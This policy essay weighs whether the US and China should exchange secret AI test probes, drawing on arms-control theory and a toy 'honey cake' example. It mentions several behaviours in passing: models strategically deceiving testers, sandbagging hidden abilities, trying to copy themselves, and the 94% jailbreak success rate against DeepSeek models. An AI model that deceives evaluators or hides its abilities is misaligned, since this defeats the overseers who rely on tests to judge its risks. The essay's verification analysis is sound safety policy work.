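There is also some evidence that models themselves may deceive testers. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, *Foreign Affairs*, 2026) reports that in July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab evaluated 18 large language models across seven areas of risk and found warning signs of strategic deception in several. Warning signs in one lab's tests don't show how often a model would sandbag when a foreign government tested it, so the fall to 0.1 remains an assumption.

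The verifier could counter sandbagging with better elicitation, for example by training the model further until the hidden ability appears. This might raise the added detection rate from 0.1 to 0.3 and the gain to 5.4 million euros. But if the training took place on the rival's computers, the verifier would expose one of its best methods. If that added 2 million euros to the cost, the total of 6 million would still exceed the gain.

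### The argument against sharing

An official who opposes sharing a probe could argue as follows:

1. The rival lacks what the probe conveys.
2. It would use this to the verifier's harm.
3. The verifier can't remove the content without spoiling the test.
4. The verdict would change too little to make up for the harm.

Most of the cost disappears if the rival already has the information, wouldn't use it against the verifier, or never receives it. If the official is wrong only about the verdict, the cost remains and the verifier has to weigh it against the gain. The strength of the argument therefore depends on the danger the probe tests for.

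### Whether the rival lacks the information

A large rival state probably already knows much of what it could learn from a probe about well-known pathogens, older chemical weapons and, if it has a nuclear arsenal, the basics of nuclear weapons. In these cases, the chance that the rival lacks the information is close to zero, so the expected harm from revealing it is also close to zero, even if the weapon is very destructive.

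This objection fails for information that few people have, such as an undisclosed software flaw, a specialist's unpublished judgement about a pathogen, or accurate figures for an advanced warhead. It also fails for third parties, since a terrorist group may not know things that every major power knows. A verifier that uses the objection to justify sharing a biology probe must therefore still consider how well the rival would guard the probe.

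Elicitation methods often become common knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks and is now built into the standing instructions of some reasoning models. If the rival would discover a method on its own in six months, the verifier loses only six months of advantage by revealing it, though RAND thinks even that could matter.

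### Whether the rival would do harm with it

The rival has little reason to misuse a probe if the danger threatens both states. This objection is strongest for loss of human control, because a model that escapes its developer may harm the developer's country first. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two governments to share their concerns about this danger at their September 2026 dialogue. The objection also has some force for contagious diseases, but very little for a cyber probe that describes weaknesses in the verifier's own power grid.

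Even a rival with good intentions may become stronger. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Sheehan (2026) admits that there is sometimes a fine line between working out how to test for an ability and working out how to build it. He suggests weighing gains in safety against gains in capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he writes, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it.

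Whether that is right depends on what the state fears from the rival. Suppose "25% safer" means a quarter less expected harm from accidents with the rival's models, and "2% more capable" means 2% more expected harm from their hostile use. The trade reduces the state's total expected harm as long as it expects less than 12.5 times as much harm from hostile use as from accidents, because 0.25/0.02 = 12.5. That seems a reasonable bet in peacetime, but a government that expects a war may disagree.

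RAND gives two reasons for caution. First, research into how models work internally, which scientists mostly pursue for safety, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. These designs particularly help developers who are short of chips. Second, a safer system may encourage its owner to take more risks. American officials decided against sharing nuclear weapon locks with Pakistan partly because they feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to launch if it had better control over them.

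Guest and Williams mention another possible harm, which could occur even if the rival misuses nothing. A rival that is less uncertain about the verifier's abilities may act more boldly. It might also race harder to build better AI models, although researchers disagree about this. In one formal model of an AI race, more openness about abilities makes the race more dangerous, but in a more recent one it does so only when a small lead greatly improves a country's chance of winning.

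### Whether the verifier can remove the content

The verifier can keep its reference answers to itself, use a proxy, or in theory run a sealed test that shows the rival only the result. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations of test environments that keep the test data private. Knight and Singer suggest that researchers could use harmless experiments to measure whether an AI model helps people in a real laboratory, as the American trial with 153 beginners did.

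This objection is strongest for loss of control. To test whether a model tries to copy itself to another computer, the verifier needs a simulated network but no pathogen or secret weapon design. In biology and chemistry, a good proxy may be enough if the verifier mainly wants to clear a model, but it may need the hazardous test itself to accuse its rival.

In cyber security, the verifier can measure general skill with an invented network and a planted flaw. To learn whether the model can break into a particular port, it has to describe something very like that port. For advanced nuclear weapon designs, American secrecy law largely settles what can be shared, because the United States would have to leave out the sensitive content even if that spoiled the test.

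Daley calls the general requirement filterability, meaning that inspectors should be able to separate evidence of compliance from other secrets, and that the inspected state should be able to check what they collected and kept. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but says it doesn't show that the same is possible against a determined state. For probes, the verifier would want the same assurance about what the rival collected, but filtering would not hide the fact that the verifier had asked for the test.

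### Whether the verdict would change anything

A verdict has value only if some possible result would change what the verifier does. If the honey cake state had already decided to sell its recipe as a cookbook, it would gain nothing from the test. Sharing may also add little to the detection rate, because the state can learn enough without it. Knight and Singer cite American government research in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Common methods of getting around safeguards produced harmful answers from DeepSeek's models 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models. DeepSeek had published the model, so American testers didn't need China's help to find this out.

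The broader case for openness about what models can do suggests that verdicts have more effect than the official assumes. Developers who underestimate their models are likely to protect them too weakly, and governments tend to act once they see clear evidence of a dangerous ability. The engineers who build models already know them well, so published findings mostly inform people outside the laboratories, including the officials who have to respond. On this view, better public understanding outweighs the harm from somewhat faster progress in AI. But the case is about what models can do in general, so it doesn't justify publishing a working cyberattack along with the finding.

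In cyber security, a verdict can be very useful because companies can repair software and hospitals can disconnect old machines within days or weeks of a warning. A biological warning takes longer to act on, but a government could use it to stockpile protective equipment or tighten checks on DNA orders. The official has a good point about nuclear weapons. China can already build them, so a verdict that a Chinese model can help design one would matter mainly if other countries or groups could use the model.

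Loss of control is the most awkward case because a reassuring verdict is least reliable for the most dangerous models, those that can deceive their evaluators into giving one. A verdict that a model is dangerous would still be valuable, since neither the model nor its developer has much reason to fake it.

### Coe and Vaynman's trade-off

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in arms control. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so seldom agree to limit their weapons, although an agreement would save both sides a great deal of money. They argue that fear of cheating is only part of the explanation, because a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect it. But inspectors may also see things that would help their own state in a war.

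An agreement therefore has to meet what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency and security requirements. Monitoring must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

A simplified version of their model shows how the limits arise. Suppose the rival has promised not to train a model that can reconstruct secret recipes. Secret training would cost it 2 million euros and have a 20% chance of success in a given year. Success would leave it 50 million better off than if it were punished for cheating. The temptation to cheat is therefore 0.2 × 50 − 2, or 8 million. The honey cake state can offer a reward worth up to 16 million for keeping the promise, which it will withdraw if it learns of any cheating.

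In the model, successful cheating always becomes public. Failed cheating becomes known only if the monitoring detects it, which happens with probability *t*. Ignoring a small discount for waiting a year, the rival keeps its promise if

16 × (0.2 + 0.8*t*) ≥ 8,

so *t* must be at least 0.375. Now suppose the rival can safely allow enough inspections for a detection rate of 0.6. Any rate from 0.375 to 0.6 would support an agreement. If the rival's other secret recipes were in the same bakeries and it could safely allow only 0.3, no level of monitoring would satisfy both sides.

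Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether the two states were complying, they could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. The trade-off between detecting cheating and exposing secrets is worse when a state keeps other secrets close to the thing it has agreed to limit. For example, a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs is easier to monitor than a ban on turning the material into weapons, because inspectors need to visit a few large plants to monitor the first but might need to visit many military bases to monitor the second.

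Coe and Vaynman support the theory with cases that include Iraq in the 1990s. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France wanted them in order to watch Germany. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. This suggests that the problem is common, though other causes may also have prevented agreements.

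### When the inspector is exposed too

In this theory, the inspected state is the one that risks its secrets. Daley applies the theory to AI and likewise worries about what monitors could learn from a country's data centres. But a state that tests a rival's model with secret probes risks its own secrets too, so an agreement has to meet a third requirement.

Suppose the verifier needs at least 12 probes for a good enough detection rate, and the tested state would accept up to 30 before the transcripts revealed too much about its model. If only the tested state had secrets, the two could agree on any number from 12 to 30. But if the verifier will expose no more than 10 of its probes, they can't reach an agreement.

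The tested state can't solve this by offering more access. Even if it opened its entire data centre, the verifier would still hesitate to bring the honey cake probe inside. The verifier can withhold the probe without anyone's permission, and a tested state with something to hide would welcome that decision.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the inspecting side can't credibly promise not to exploit what it sees. When probes are shared, the tested state also has this problem, because it can't credibly promise not to train on them. The verifier would probably notice an attack or a military build-up, but a developer could add ten probes to a huge training set without leaving any visible sign.

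Exposure also weakens later monitoring. In the model, more openness always improves detection, but a probe may detect less once the rival has read it. Coe and Vaynman compare their trade-off with Carnegie and Carson's disclosure dilemma, which a verifier that sends probes to its rival can face even if it never accuses anyone.

In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results still hold when both sides can arm. They don't model an inspector with secrets of its own. If the United States and China tested each other's models, each would hold some of the other's probes, which might make both more careful with them. This is only a guess, and such caution wouldn't stop a clerk from selling the probes.

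*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that new monitoring tools can make arms control harder if they also improve espionage. Daley describes a cycle in which a state that fears espionage restricts access, the restriction leaves doubts, and critics at home use the doubts to demand more access. Probes could create a similar cycle. If a cautious verifier sends only a few harmless tasks, its verdict will be easy to dispute, and the tested state will demand to see more of the evidence.

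How much doubt to accept is a political choice. Daley recalls that in early 1963, during talks on a complete nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspections.

### Where specialists draw the line

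Researchers disagree about how close cooperation between two rivals should come to sharing the probes themselves. RAND is the most cautious and prefers nontechnical subjects. In a January 2025 commentary, it suggests discussing incident reporting, risk management and "red lines" at which an ability becomes a serious concern. It still wants American and Chinese experts to start meeting, because relationships built now could make closer cooperation possible later. It adds that the United States could learn from China about incident reporting, which all three of China's AI regulations at the time required in some form.

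Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of technical work and judged evaluations and shared infrastructure harder to cooperate on than protocols and verification methods. They think joint work on evaluations is unlikely to advance the best models directly. Their main concerns are that a rival could use elicitation techniques to improve its own models, that a good test could guide someone trying to build a dangerous capability, and that joint exercises could give a rival privileged access to the other side's systems. They still say states shouldn't avoid cooperation on evaluations. Rivals could, for instance, study how to make tests more reliable or measure whether models give false or biased answers.

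Even allies have reason to be careful about what they share. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considers what the British and American AI safety institutes should give to an international network of similar bodies. She would share evaluation standards, testing software and definitions of an AI incident by default. She puts detailed evaluation methods, possibly including the tasks and elicitation techniques, in a "Gray Area" where the institutes should decide case by case. Sharing these methods would help more institutes run tests, but a leak could help someone draw out the abilities the tests are meant to find.

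The network didn't include China when it launched in 2024. If the case for sharing detailed methods among its members is doubtful, the case for giving them to a rival must be weaker. But part of Thurnherr's concern is that each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and a verifier that tests one rival's model adds only one recipient.

Others are more willing to discuss testing with China. Sheehan thinks sharing approaches to testing for dangerous new abilities could be one of the most valuable results of US-China talks. If technical exchanges proved too risky, he suggests the two sides discuss testing in broader terms. Knight and Singer want the two countries to cooperate on how to run tests without sharing the tests' content. The countries would discuss how to organise a red team (a group that tries to break a model's safeguards) or how to keep a laboratory study safe. They would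 withhold the exact methods for making a model misbehave and the biological or chemical knowledge that makes misbehaviour dangerous.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) agree with Knight and Singer about which subjects the talks should cover, and also recommend exchanging testing protocols and red-teaming techniques. They see the talks as a regular exchange between experts rather than a negotiation, with neither side making its precautions conditional on the other's.

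None of these authors proposes giving a rival complete secret probes. Exchanging methods gives away much less, but it doesn't produce a verdict. If the honey cake state explains how to build a simulated kitchen, the rival may test its own model better, but the state still has to take the rival's word for the result. Sheehan answers that talks can reveal whether the other side understands a risk and has worked on it, even when neither side trusts the other. That is useful evidence about the rival's precautions, but much weaker evidence about what a particular model can do.

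### How the balance looks from Beijing

Chinese experts who deal with foreign counterparts tend to stress the shared danger. Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, told an audience at the US Capitol in April 2026 that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe", according to the press article *MAD problem*. He and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, called for global efforts to regulate AI development and even slow it down. They were speaking to Americans they wanted to persuade. Chinese experts tend to see AI mainly as a source of economic growth, according to the article.

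Official accounts of the talks with Washington don't show whether Beijing would exchange probes. The containment warning from the state-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian, the rules on sharing software flaws and the draft export controls suggest that it would be careful. A government that considers it too dangerous to export AI skilled at writing malicious code would probably hesitate to send abroad a probe that teaches the same skill.

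It is also unclear who would write China's probes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. As of June 2025, it mainly represented China abroad and didn't appear to be set up to test advanced models itself. The Shanghai AI Lab has more experience with testing. The number of papers on advanced AI safety published in China each month also rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a Jewish World Review column citing the research group Concordia AI.

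China would gain more from agreed tests than the United States. American testers can download many leading Chinese models, so they might already detect a dangerous ability 60% of the time. Chinese testers can't download the best American models and might detect it only 20% of the time. If secret probes raised both rates to 80%, detection would improve by 20 percentage points for the United States and 60 for China. With the other numbers from the honey cake example, the United States would gain 3.6 million euros and China 10.8 million. The difference would shrink if China stopped publishing its most capable models.

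The United States may also have more to expose. RAND wrote in early 2025 that the United States clearly led China in technical safety research, although Sheehan warned in July 2026 that this lead was far from guaranteed. American officials might therefore want something else in return for agreeing to tests, and Chinese officials might ask for access to advanced chips. Sheehan, MacCarthy and Schonander all want to keep such bargains out of the talks. Sheehan says the United States should walk away if China is only interested in looser chip controls.
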